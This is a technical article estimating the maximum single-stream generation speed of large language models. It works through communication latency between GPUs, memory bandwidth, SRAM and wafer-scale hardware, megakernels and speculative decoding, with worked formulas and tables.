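In a two-dimensional layout, $N$ GPUs form a square grid, and every matrix is cut along both its dimensions. Pope, Douglas and colleagues at Google used this layout in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022). They showed that the data each chip exchanges stays constant as the number of chips grows if matrices are cut along one dimension, but falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ if they are cut along both. Each all-reduce then involves only the $\sqrt{N}$ GPUs in one row or column of the grid, which takes $2(\sqrt{N}-1)$ hops around a ring. But this layout needs an all-reduce after every multiplication, and a standard layer has four in succession: one for the queries, keys and values, one for the output of attention, and two in the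 feed-forward network.

The time per token is then

$$t(N) = L\,r\,h \cdot 2(\sqrt{N} - 1) + \frac{W}{N B}$$

with $L$ layers, $r$ all-reduces per layer, a hop time $h$, $W$ bytes of weights and a memory bandwidth $B$ per GPU. (The arithmetic doesn't appear because, up to the critical batch size, it takes no longer than the reading.) More GPUs make the second term smaller and the first one larger.

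To find the best number, write $H = Lrh$ for the time that a pass would need if each all-reduce were a single hop, and $M = W/B$ for the time that one GPU would need to read the whole model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{dt}{dN} = \frac{H}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{M}{N^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N^* = \left(\frac{M}{H}\right)^{2/3}$$

and putting this back into the formula gives the shortest possible time:

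$$t_{\min} = 3\,H^{2/3} M^{1/3} - 2H$$

For large models the last term is fairly small. If $M$ is less than $H$, a single GPU is fastest, but this doesn't happen with large models.

Take Llama 3 70B at 16 bits. One H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read its 140 gigabytes (and couldn't hold them). Erdil assumes 1 microsecond per hop, so 80 layers with four all-reduces each give $H = 0.32$ milliseconds. The best number of GPUs is $(42/0.32)^{2/3}$, or about 26. Other numbers of GPUs give the following, by the same formula:

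| H100s | Hops | Reading | Total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 234 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

Eight GPUs reach two thirds of the maximum speed. Going from 26 GPUs to 256 cuts the speed by more than half.

Erdil gives these maximum speeds for five models, all at 16 bits on H100s:

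| Model | Best number of H100s | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 |

PaLM is a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion weights. OpenAI never published the design of GPT-4, so that row is based on an unofficial description from 2023.

### What the formula implies for faster models

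For large models, the time is roughly proportional to $H^{2/3} M^{1/3}$, so doubling the memory bandwidth multiplies the speed by $2^{1/3}$, a gain of 26%, compared with up to 100% on a single chip. Halving the hop time multiplies the speed by $2^{2/3}$, a gain of 59%. (For Llama 3 70B, where the term $-2H$ still matters a little, the exact gains are 31% and 54%.) Halving the hop time helps more because, at the best number of GPUs, the hops take about twice as long as the reading.

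Depth also costs more than width. The number of weights grows in proportion to $L d^2$, where $d$ is the width of the model, the length of a token's vector. Since $H$ is proportional to $L$, the time grows as

$$L^{2/3} \cdot (L d^2)^{1/3} = L\, d^{2/3}$$

Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights but increases the time per token by only 59%. A company wanting a fast model could therefore build a wide and shallow one, but would have to check how that affects quality.

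Another option is to run parts of a layer in parallel. In PaLM, attention and the feed-forward network take the same input, and the layer adds their outputs. This halves the number of successive all-reduces. Pope and colleagues tested a version of PaLM that runs the two one after the other, as is usual, and found that each step took 14% longer. Doubling $r$ would be expected to add 59%, but their test used a batch of 512 streams on 64 chips, where memory and arithmetic took up more of the time.

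How speed depends on model size follows from one more assumption. In a family of dense models that DeepMind trained in 2022, the number of layers grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights. If $L \propto N_w^{1/4}$, where $N_w$ is the number of weights, then

$$t \propto \left(N_w^{1/4}\right)^{2/3} \cdot N_w^{1/3} = N_w^{1/2}$$

A model with a hundred times as many weights would be only ten times slower if it ran on the best number of chips for its size. This inverse square root rule applies to dense models. Mixture-of-experts models don't follow it, because they don't read most of their weights for each token.

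### Comparison with measured speeds

Pope and colleagues had already noticed in their data that the best time per token grows roughly with the square root of model size, but they had no formula to explain it. From their charts, Erdil reads best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from 4 milliseconds, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 for the two larger models. Erdil calls this almost exact agreement, which slightly overstates the fit for the middle model, but the trend is right over a 68-fold range of sizes.

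The same data support the cube root in the formula. Pope and colleagues measured 36.9 milliseconds per token for the largest PaLM with 16-bit weights and 28.5 milliseconds with 8-bit weights. Halving the bytes per weight therefore made generation 29% faster, compared with the 26% the formula predicts.

These comparisons test how speed changes with size and precision, but they don't test the absolute speed. The largest PaLM ran on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each with a memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. Together, the chips could have read the 8-bit weights in 7 milliseconds, a quarter of the measured time. The system also served 64 streams at once, so some of the remaining time went to other work.

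Commercial services show a similar pattern. In 2024 the fastest provider on NVIDIA GPUs offered Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The square root rule predicts 135 for the 70B model based on the 8B model's speed. Both measured speeds are well below the maximum in the table.

Erdil also cites Groq, whose chips keep the weights in SRAM and read them at up to 80 terabytes per second. That is 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the best one on NVIDIA hardware. The formula seems to fit, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9, but this is partly luck. Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues report in *SHIP* that a hop between Groq's chips takes only 0.3 microseconds, and with that hop time the formula would predict a factor of more than six.

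### The full model

The simple formula leaves out a lot, and Erdil goes on to build a more complete model. It includes the limited bandwidth of the network, the KV cache and mixtures of experts, and assumes that an H100 sustains 75% of its peak memory bandwidth. For latency, it uses figures from the source code of NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. An all-reduce in a system of $N$ GPUs and $n$ servers takes, in microseconds,

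$$t_{\text{reduce}} = 6.8 + 1.2\left(\sqrt{N/n} - 1\right) + 10 \log_2 \sqrt{n}$$

The 6.8-microsecond overhead applies to each all-reduce even if the GPUs have almost nothing to send. Launching a kernel before each all-reduce adds another 4 microseconds. Llama 3 70B needs 320 all-reduces per token, so these two overheads add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token. Even with infinitely fast memory and instant hops, the model could not exceed 290 tokens per second if it generated one token per pass.

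The full model's maximum speeds, for a single stream on H100s, are:

| Model | Best number of H100s | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (8-bit) | 14 | 215 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 125 | 199 |
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 24 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 48 | 122 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit) | 460 | 106 |

These numbers include the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts 80% of them. Without it, at one token per pass, Llama 3 70B reaches 152 tokens per second on H100s and 132 on A100s. The H100 has 65% more bandwidth than the A100, but the maximum speed is only 15% higher.

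Large batches also slow communication between chips. Erdil calculates that with 100 streams and a model width of 10,000, sending the data adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce on a server with eight H100s. Fast systems therefore have to use batches well below the critical size, even though the simple formula assumes that adding streams up to that size takes no extra time.

### What newer kernels and networks have changed

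Several of these assumptions no longer hold, most importantly that an all-reduce needs more hops as the number of GPUs grows. The H100 servers in Erdil's model have eight GPUs each, but in a modern NVIDIA rack, switches connect 72 GPUs so that each can write directly into the memory of all the others. Every GPU can then send its whole vector to all the others at once and add up what it receives. This "one-shot" method moves more data than a ring, but a single token's vector is so small that this hardly matters.

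*Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum time for a small all-reduce on NVIDIA's GB200. A GPU needs 0.306 microseconds to fetch the data from its cache and 0.792 to write it to another GPU, and the receiver needs 0.306 to fetch it. The total is 1.404 microseconds regardless of the number of GPUs, because all the writes happen at the same time. For very small messages, the paper's software came within 7% of this limit with two GPUs and within about 70% with 64, or roughly 2.4 microseconds. On four GPUs, it cut the average time of a small all-reduce from 11 microseconds with NCCL's ring to 2.37.

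Much of the gain comes from dropping the barrier, a separate signal by which all GPUs confirm that their data is ready. The receiving GPUs can detect this from the data itself, for instance by filling the memory beforehand with a value that shouldn't occur in a calculation and waiting until it is overwritten. *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) uses the same idea and reports a measured barrier time of 4.3 microseconds on a B300 GPU, longer than the 3.3 microseconds for an entire one-kilobyte all-reduce. On the older H100, such an all-reduce takes 2.5 microseconds, so the 6.8 in the full model is out of date even for the hardware it describes.

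If 64 GPUs sit in one rack, Llama 3 70B needs only the simple cut with two all-reduces per layer, not the grid with four. At 2.4 microseconds each, 160 all-reduces take 0.38 milliseconds, and reading the weights at the H100's memory bandwidth takes another 0.66 milliseconds. The limit is therefore about 950 tokens per second, while Erdil's formula gives 194 for the same number of GPUs. Speed also keeps rising until the rack is full, with smaller and smaller gains, instead of peaking at 26 GPUs.

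Software can also reduce the launch delays. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, gives the example of a Llama model with about a billion weights. The bandwidth of an H100 would allow 1,350 passes per second, but 112 kernels with a stall of 5 microseconds each reduce this to 770. The group fused the whole pass into a single "megakernel". *Mirage Persistent Kernel* (2025) automates this step and makes inference up to 1.7 times faster. Megakernels have only recently reached full serving systems. The AI company Cohere (2026) built one after finding that the popular serving software vLLM reached 185 tokens per second on an H100, although the bandwidth allowed 470.

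Erdil also points out that GPUs could read some weights while they wait for an exchange, which the model doesn't account for. One layer of a 70-billion-weight model takes up 1.75 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the SRAM of 35 H100s could hold all of it. With more GPUs than that, most of the waiting and the reading could overlap.

Faster exchanges have so far helped real systems only modestly. In tests on several models with long contexts and eight streams, Shen and colleagues' software cut the time per token by 7 to 13% on four GPUs and by 9 to 11% on eight. In the system that Wang and colleagues profiled, all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds per step, so even instant communication would have saved no more than 11.4%. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports an improvement of up to 19% on eight GPUs, close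 to the 18% that the simple formula gives for Llama 3 70B on eight H100s. Erdil's claim that latency is the main bottleneck holds for systems that spread a model over dozens of GPUs to maximize speed. Most systems don't do this, and they still spend most of their time reading memory and doing other work on each GPU.

Engineers divide the work differently for mixture-of-experts models, usually by placing whole experts on different GPUs. The GPUs send each token to the experts the router picked, then collect the results. Erdil estimates that this requires far less communication than splitting every matrix across GPUs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope said that experts have become so small that splitting them is no longer worthwhile.

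Storing each expert whole on one GPU slows weight reading for a single stream. If 64 GPUs each hold 14 of Kimi K3's 896 experts, the 16 experts chosen in a layer sit on at most 16 GPUs, and the rest have no expert weights to read except the shared ones. With random placement, two or more of the chosen experts share a GPU in about 85% of layers, and the other GPUs have to wait for it. On 64 Rubin GPUs, this uneven load raises the reading time from 0.04 milliseconds per token to roughly 0.2.

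The exchanges take longer than that. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and each needs at least two exchanges. Even at the GB200's limit of 1.4 microseconds per exchange, they add up to 0.26 milliseconds per token. If the reading were split perfectly evenly across the GPUs, one stream could then get about 3,300 tokens per second at one token per pass. It could get a little over 2,000 if each expert were stored whole on a single GPU. Both figures exclude kernel launches and other software delays.

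## How far faster memory and tighter chips raise the ceiling

Exchanges between chips take up almost nine tenths of the 0.3 milliseconds that Kimi K3 would need per token on 64 Rubin GPUs. Better hardware could speed up both these exchanges and reading from memory. Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA's research group built a model called LIMINAL ("LLM Inference Memory-bandwidth And Latency") to calculate by how much. It describes a chip by only a few numbers (arithmetic rate, memory size, memory bandwidth and the time an exchange takes), so it also works for chips that nobody has built yet.

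### The equation

The time for one decode step is

$$t = \max(t_{\text{arithmetic}},\ t_{\text{memory}}) + t_{\text{exposed}}$$

The maximum is the same as in Erdil's formula. During an exchange the chips neither read nor calculate, so that time comes on top. With $P$ chips of bandwidth $B$ working on each layer, $W$ bytes of weights and $K$ bytes of KV cache for each of $b$ streams,

$$t_{\text{memory}} = \frac{W + bK}{P B}, \qquad t_{\text{exposed}} = 3 L \tau + 0.1\,\mu\text{s} \times S$$

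where $L$ is the number of layers, $\tau$ the time for one exchange, and $S$ the number of pipeline stages if the model needs several groups of chips in a row. The factor of 3 is higher than the usual two all-reduces per layer because Davies and colleagues also divide the KV cache by position in the text. They set $\tau$ to 200 nanoseconds for fewer than 16 chips and to 1.5 microseconds for larger groups, with at most 128 chips per layer. Mixture-of-experts models need another 0.8 microseconds per layer for routing, plus the time spent waiting for the busiest expert.

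Take Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, with 8-bit weights and a short context. It runs on 128 chips with HBM3, the generation of memory in current GPUs, at 4 terabytes per second each:

$$\frac{405 \times 10^9}{128 \times 4 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.79 \text{ ms to read}, \qquad 3 \times 126 \times 1.5\ \mu\text{s} \approx 0.57 \text{ ms to exchange}$$

The total of 1.36 milliseconds allows 736 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues get 776. (The equation gives exactly their number if their gigabytes and terabytes are binary ones, which are 7 and 10% larger.)

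With infinitely fast memory, the exchanges would still take 0.57 milliseconds per token, so the model could not exceed about 1,800 tokens per second. If each exchange took 200 nanoseconds, that ceiling would rise to about 13,000.

### Five kinds of memory

Davies and colleagues compare five kinds of chip. HBM4 is the next generation of the memory stacks that sit beside the processor. 3D-stacked DRAM puts the memory directly above or below the processor, so connections can run through the chip's whole area, not just along its edges. The SRAM chip has only SRAM for memory. The wafer-scale design keeps 25 processors on one piece of silicon, which cuts the time for an exchange to 0.8 microseconds.

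The last three columns of the table show the equation's results for Llama 3 405B, again with a short context. Each layer runs on 128 chips, except in the last row, where it runs on a single wafer.

| Type | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory | Units needed to hold the weights | Reading | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 | 96 GB | 5 | 0.79 ms | 0.57 ms | 740 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 GB | 3 | 0.18 ms | 0.57 ms | 1,350 |
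| 3D-stacked DRAM | 30 | 36 GB | 12 | 0.11 ms | 0.57 ms | 1,490 |
| SRAM | 117 | 0.5 GB | about 800 | 0.03 ms | 0.57 ms | 1,680 |
| Wafer-scale | 2,250 | 11 GB | 37 | 0.18 ms | 0.30 ms | 2,070 |

Going from HBM3 to SRAM multiplies the bandwidth by 29 but the speed by only 2.3. The wafer is fastest because its exchanges are shorter, even though it reads a layer more slowly than 128 SRAM chips do. Davies and colleagues get 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for the newer designs across the models they study, at a context of 128,000 tokens.

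They also write that quadrupling the bandwidth makes generation about three times as fast. For Llama 3 405B, this is true only if exchanges take 200 nanoseconds. At the 1.5 microseconds they assume for a system of this size, generation is 78% faster.

Fast memory also changes how many chips should share a layer. Suppose eight chips can complete an exchange in 200 nanoseconds. With HBM3, spreading each layer over 128 chips is faster if the larger group needs less than about 32 microseconds per exchange. The break-even time falls to 4.4 microseconds with 3D-stacked DRAM and 1.3 with SRAM. So if an exchange among 128 SRAM chips takes 1.5 microseconds, groups of eight would be slightly faster than the 128-chip groups in the table, at around 1,900 tokens per second.

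Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can easily reach 2,000 tokens per second, but that going beyond 10,000 will take smaller models, shorter contexts or algorithms that do more in parallel. The equation narrowly supports this for the 405-billion-weight model, which would run at about 9,700 tokens per second with 128 SRAM chips and 200-nanosecond exchanges. Llama 3 70B would reach about 19,000 on the same hardware.

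Nobody has shown a 200-nanosecond exchange among 128 chips that run a language model. A signal crosses two metres of cable in about 10 nanoseconds, so distance isn't the obstacle. Davies and colleagues point to Anton, a supercomputer for simulating molecules, where a hop between neighbouring chips takes 50 nanoseconds, but an exchange among 128 chips takes several hops or a pass through a switch.

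### Higher limits for sparse models

Sankaralingam, one of the four researchers, gave higher limits in a later talk, *Serving Intelligence*. He said established technology can easily reach 5,000 tokens per second, and described a "path to 50,000 and 100,000" that needs new algorithms and more flexible hardware.

The hardware behind the 5,000 is the same as before, up to 128 chips with HBM3. What changed is the choice of models and the way of counting their weights. The table compares the maximum speed of a single stream in the paper, at a context of 128,000 tokens, with the figures from the talk:

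| Model | Paper, 8 chips | Paper, 128 chips | Talk, 8 chips | Talk, 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 80 | 743 | 80 | 780 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 657 | 522 | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 | – | – | doesn't fit | 2,600 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | – | 3,200 | 5,000 |

The dense Llama model hardly moves, while DeepSeek V3 becomes ten times faster on eight chips. In the paper, the chips read every expert for every token. The talk apparently counts only the active weights, as Erdil does. Sankaralingam lists 61 billion of them for DeepSeek V3, and eight chips would need 1.9 milliseconds to read these at 8 bits, which matches the 522 tokens per second. (DeepSeek's own count is 37 billion, which would make the model faster still.)

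The figure of 5,000 tokens per second is for gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI that has 36 layers and uses only about 5 billion weights per token. By the LIMINAL equation, 128 chips read those weights in 0.01 milliseconds and spend 0.19 milliseconds on exchanges and routing, so faster memory would do almost nothing for this model. By the same reasoning, 50,000 tokens per second looks very far away on any hardware of this kind. A pass would have to take 20 microseconds, or 0.56 microseconds per layer for gpt-oss-120B, and three exchanges at 200 nanoseconds each already take longer than that. This is why the talk calls for new algorithms, although it doesn't specify which ones.

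### Why Erdil's limits are so much lower

Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, on 48 H100s with speculative decoding. LIMINAL gives a limit of over 700 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

Precision doesn't contribute to this gap, because both estimates use 8-bit weights here. It does matter for Erdil's simpler formula, which used 16 bits. Bandwidth accounts for a little of the gap, because LIMINAL's chips read at the full 4 terabytes per second, while Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 75% of 3.35 terabytes per second. With 128 chips, reading the weights would take about 1.3 milliseconds under Erdil's assumption and 0.8 under LIMINAL's.

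Most of the difference comes from exchanges between chips. In Erdil's grid layout, each layer needs four exchanges, or 504 per token. Each takes a fixed 6.8 microseconds, plus 4 to launch a kernel, so these overheads alone add up to 5.4 milliseconds, four times as long as LIMINAL's entire pass. The way the chips are connected widens the gap. For 128 H100s in 16 servers, Erdil's formula gives 29 microseconds per all-reduce, while LIMINAL assumes 1.5 for the same number of chips, as if one very fast switch connected them all.

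Erdil took these delays from NVIDIA's communication software, while Davies and colleagues took theirs from chips with unusually fast links. Measurements on H100s with standard software support Erdil's figures. *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall* (2026) reports a minimum of about 23 microseconds for a small all-reduce among four H100s in one server, even though the links carry large messages at 77% of their measured capacity. For a model with 80 layers and two all-reduces per layer, that adds 3.7 milliseconds per token. In NVIDIA's own test of a Gemma 2 model on eight H100s, all-reduces took about 23% of decode time.

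Newer systems have moved closer to LIMINAL's assumption. The HBM3 chip in LIMINAL corresponds to one of the two pieces of silicon in a B200, so 128 of them equal 64 GPUs, which fit in a single modern rack. Shen and colleagues cut the time for a small all-reduce among 64 GPUs to about 2.4 microseconds. With 2.4 microseconds instead of 1.5, the equation gives about 590 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B.

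LIMINAL is optimistic in other ways too. It assumes that chips always request data early enough and that software adds no delay. Davies and colleagues checked it against a much more detailed simulation of a commercial chip, which they don't name, using 4-bit weights, a context of 100,000 tokens and 16 or 32 streams:

| Model | LIMINAL | Detailed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,053 | 463 |
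| Llama 3 405B | 495 | 283 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 537 | 342 |

The detailed simulation reaches 44 to 64% of LIMINAL's speeds, so halving LIMINAL's numbers is a reasonable rule of thumb. Erdil's model estimates the speeds a 2024 data centre could reach with its existing communication software, while LIMINAL estimates speeds that a very good engineering team might get close to.

### Faster DRAM

The real designs differ a lot in how many units a large model takes. Here are the numbers for Kimi K3, whose weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes, without any KV cache:

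| Unit | Memory | Bandwidth | Units for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU (HBM4) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 5 |
| Groq's first chip (SRAM) | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | about 6,100 |
| Groq 3 chip (SRAM) | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 2,800 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (wafer) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 32 |

Rubin is close to LIMINAL's HBM4 chip, with slightly more bandwidth and 50% more memory. A rack of 72 GPUs has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for 14 copies of Kimi K3. NVIDIA gives the rack's total bandwidth as 1.6 petabytes per second, but that is based on the originally announced 22 terabytes per second per GPU. At 19.2 terabytes per second per GPU, the total is 1.4 petabytes per second. HBM4 doesn't sacrifice capacity, but it speeds up single streams by less than the increase in bandwidth, for the reasons above.

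HBM still has room to improve. In August 2026, NVIDIA presented a version that moves the memory controller, the circuit that manages reads and writes, from the processor into the memory stack. According to StorageReview, this raises bandwidth, lowers the memory's power use and frees area on the processor.

Stacking DRAM directly under the processor raises the ceiling further. At Hot Chips 2026, an annual processor conference, the start-up d-Matrix showed Raptor, a chip with up to four layers of DRAM beneath the compute die. HotHardware compares this to how AMD now puts extra cache under the cores of its desktop processors, which keeps the hot cores next to the cooler. d-Matrix's earlier chips relied on large amounts of SRAM, so the company is giving up some speed for more capacity. In LIMINAL's version, each chip has about a fifth as much memory as an HBM4 chip, but 12 could still hold Llama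 3 405B.

*RPU* (2026), a research proposal, describes a system of small chips with far more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic than a GPU has. In simulation, the system generated tokens from Llama 3 405B with up to 45 times lower latency than H100s with the same power budget. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the systems at equal power. An H100 devotes a lot of its power budget to arithmetic units that sit idle during decode, so a design that uses less power for arithmetic can fit more chips and memory channels into the same budget.

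### Keeping the weights in SRAM

Groq, whose technology NVIDIA has since bought, ran the first large public service that keeps all weights and KV caches in SRAM. Bitar and colleagues describe how the service works on Groq's first-generation chips. Each holds only 230 megabytes, so a model runs on hundreds or thousands of them. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters at least as much as the memory.

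The links between Groq's chips are fast mainly because the chips can exchange data without first signaling each other, as GPUs must. The time an operation takes on a GPU depends on what else is going on, but on Groq's chips it doesn't vary. SRAM responds in a fixed time and, unlike DRAM, never has to pause to refresh its contents. The compiler, the software that translates the model into instructions, can therefore work out in which clock cycle each number will be ready. It schedules every calculation in advance, along with when each chip sends and receives data. The chips' clocks drift apart slightly, and scheduled corrections bring them back into line.

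Each node has eight chips, all directly linked to one another, and connects to the four nearest nodes on each side. Any two chips in a group of 72 are therefore at most three hops apart, and each hop takes 300 nanoseconds. In a group of 136, the maximum is five hops.

If an exchange among 72 chips takes three hops, or 0.9 microseconds, LIMINAL's equation gives Llama 3 405B a time per token of 0.34 milliseconds for exchanges plus 0.07 milliseconds for reading memory. The ceiling is then about 2,400 tokens per second, on chips made with a manufacturing process that was already several generations old.

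To get there, the model needs about 1,760 chips at 8 bits per weight, in 25 groups of 72, and a single user with a context of 128,000 tokens takes up another 137. Bitar and colleagues calculate that 72 chips could hold one layer of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, together with the KV caches of 1,380 users at about 4,000 tokens each. Giving each of the model's 94 layers its own group would take almost 6,800 chips. As in any pipeline, additional stages add little room for each stream's KV cache. Davies and colleagues find that when users accept slow streams, SRAM-only systems are almost ten times less cost-effective than those with DRAM.

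The current generation, Groq 3 LPX, puts 256 chips with a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM in a rack. Its compiler again schedules every transfer in advance, which, according to NVIDIA, removes most of the start-up time that dominates small exchanges. The system also weakens the assumption behind LIMINAL's plus sign, that chips do nothing else during an exchange. A chip sends each 320-byte piece of a matrix multiplication's result as soon as it is ready, while it calculates the next one.

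NVIDIA reports an outside measurement of 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model small enough for one rack, at a context of 100,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the speed was practically the same, so reading the KV cache took hardly any time. (The system was considerably faster on programming tasks, which suggests that it often produced more than one token per pass.)

For the largest models, NVIDIA doesn't propose using SRAM alone, since Kimi K3 would need 11 racks just to hold its weights. One alternative keeps the KV cache and the attention calculation on Rubin GPUs and runs the feed-forward networks on LPX. The vectors must then travel between the two racks once for every layer with full attention. Newer attention designs make this much more practical because they have fewer such layers. Kimi K3 has only 24 among its 93 layers. But moving the vectors brings back part of the delay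 that SRAM was supposed to avoid, and NVIDIA's speeds for a 2-trillion-weight model on such a system are projections.

### Leaving the wafer whole

Chip makers usually cut each round silicon wafer into many chips. The American company Cerebras keeps almost the whole wafer as one chip. Its WSE-3, from 2024, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among about 900,000 small cores. Cerebras puts the total bandwidth at 21 petabytes per second, more than that of a thousand Rubin GPUs combined.

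That is over nine times the bandwidth and four times the memory of LIMINAL's hypothetical wafer. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3 405B would fit on 10 wafers, each holding about a tenth of the layers. Reading the weights would take 0.02 milliseconds per token in total. If an exchange across the wafer takes 0.8 microseconds, as Davies and colleagues assume for LIMINAL's wafer, the exchanges take 0.30 milliseconds per token, and the ceiling is around 3,100 tokens per second. The ninefold advantage in bandwidth therefore raises the speed by only half. Each layer stays on one wafer, so data moves between wafers only about once every dozen layers, and even a fairly slow connection between them would add little time.

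Capacity is again the weak point. At 128,000 tokens of context, one user's KV cache for this model takes up 31.5 gigabytes, almost three quarters of a wafer's SRAM. Models with compressed caches suit the design much better, but mixture-of-experts models waste much of this expensive memory, because it has to hold all the experts while each token uses only a few percent of them.

### Wiring the weights into the chip

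A chip that only ever runs one model doesn't need to store the weights in memory. Designers can build each weight into the silicon as a circuit that multiplies by that fixed number, which is smaller than a circuit that can multiply by any number. The chip then spends no time reading weights from memory.

The obstacle is cost. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that hard-wiring gpt-oss-120B in the obvious way would take at least 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, or about 220 chips of 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest size that factories can print. All copies of a normal chip are printed with the same set of photomasks, which work like stencils, but each of these 220 chips would have different weights and need its own set. The paper estimates that the masks would cost over 6 billion dollars, or about 27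 million per set. It proposes a cheaper method that encodes the weights in the metal wiring above the transistors.

Even a successful version would speed up this model only a little by eliminating weight reads, because in LIMINAL's terms, gpt-oss-120B on 128 chips with HBM3 spends only about a twentieth of each pass on them. A hard-wired design would mainly help by fitting the model onto fewer chips, making exchanges between them faster or unnecessary. But the owner could never update the weights, apart from small additions held in ordinary memory, and a new model would require new chips. Companies now replace their best models every few months, so such a chip could be outdated before it leaves the factory. The chip would also still need writable memory for the KV cache. Scaled up in proportion, the design would need more than 5,000 chips for Kimi K3.

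### One kernel for the whole pass

GPU owners can also get much faster streams without new hardware. SemiAnalysis notes that GPU memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, while the delay before the first data arrives hasn't improved. When a pass takes less than about a millisecond, these delays and the launch overhead take up most of the time.

TileRT, software for NVIDIA GPUs, reduces both with a megakernel like those from Hazy Research and Cohere. While one part of the chip calculates, other parts can fetch the next weights or send results to neighbouring GPUs. SemiAnalysis reports up to 500 tokens per second per user for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, on a single server with B200 GPUs. That is about three times as fast as ordinary software on a rack of 72 newer GPUs.

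Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so GLM-5 fits easily at 8 bits. Together they read 64 terabytes per second. The model uses about 40 billion weights per token, so reading them takes 0.6 milliseconds, but each token took 2 milliseconds. Even here, the memory is busy less than a third of the time. The main drawback of this method is its inflexibility, since engineers have to compile the kernel for a particular model and set of GPUs, and a service for many users has to handle requests that start, stop and grow unpredictably.

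## Getting several tokens out of one pass through the model

Faster memory, shorter exchanges and megakernels all make a pass quicker. A system can also produce several tokens in one pass. If a program that needs little compute predicts the next few tokens, the large model can check them all at once, because tokens that already exist can go through the layers together, like the tokens of a prompt.

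For the 70-billion-weight model on one H100, the arithmetic for six tokens takes 0.42 milliseconds. The chip can do this during the 21 milliseconds it spends reading the weights, so the pass takes no longer than it would for one token. The six tokens also share one reading of the KV cache because they belong to the same text, whereas six separate streams would each need their own cache read.

### Draft, check, resample

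Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, showed how to do this without changing what the large model writes. Their method uses a second, much smaller language model as the draft model. One round goes like this:

1. The draft model writes $g$ tokens, one after another. For each position it also gives a probability $q(x)$ for every possible token $x$.
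2. The large model runs one pass over the text and all $g$ drafted tokens. This gives its own probabilities $p(x)$ for each drafted position and for the position after the last one.
3. The program goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
4. At the first rejection, it throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

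Each round produces between 1 and $g + 1$ tokens, so the large model never needs more passes than it would without a draft.

Suppose a proof so far reads "Suppose that n is", and the large model gives "even" a probability of 60% and "odd" 40%. The draft model gives "even" 80% and "odd" 20%. When it drafts "even", the program accepts with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so "even" comes out in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases. When it drafts "odd", in 20% of cases, the program always accepts. In the remaining 20%, the program rejects "even" and outputs "odd", the only token to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. So "odd" comes out in 40% of cases, which matches the large model's probability.

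The general proof adds the same two cases. Let $\beta = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$ be the overall chance of acceptance. The draft model proposes $x$ and the program accepts it with probability $\min(p(x), q(x))$, and the replacement step produces $x$ with the missing amount:

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + (1 - \beta) \cdot \frac{p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))}{1 - \beta} = p(x)$$

A bad draft model can waste time, but it can't make the answers worse.

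Some developers accept more drafted tokens than this rule allows, which gives up the guarantee and can increase the number of passes needed to finish an answer. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) tested five looser rules on several pairs of models. For one pair, the looser rules produced 57% more tokens per pass on average, but the answers became 3.3 times as long, so finishing them took about twice as many passes. Other pairs did better, and small independent draft models from the Qwen3 family saved 10 to 46% of the passes without making answers significantly longer.

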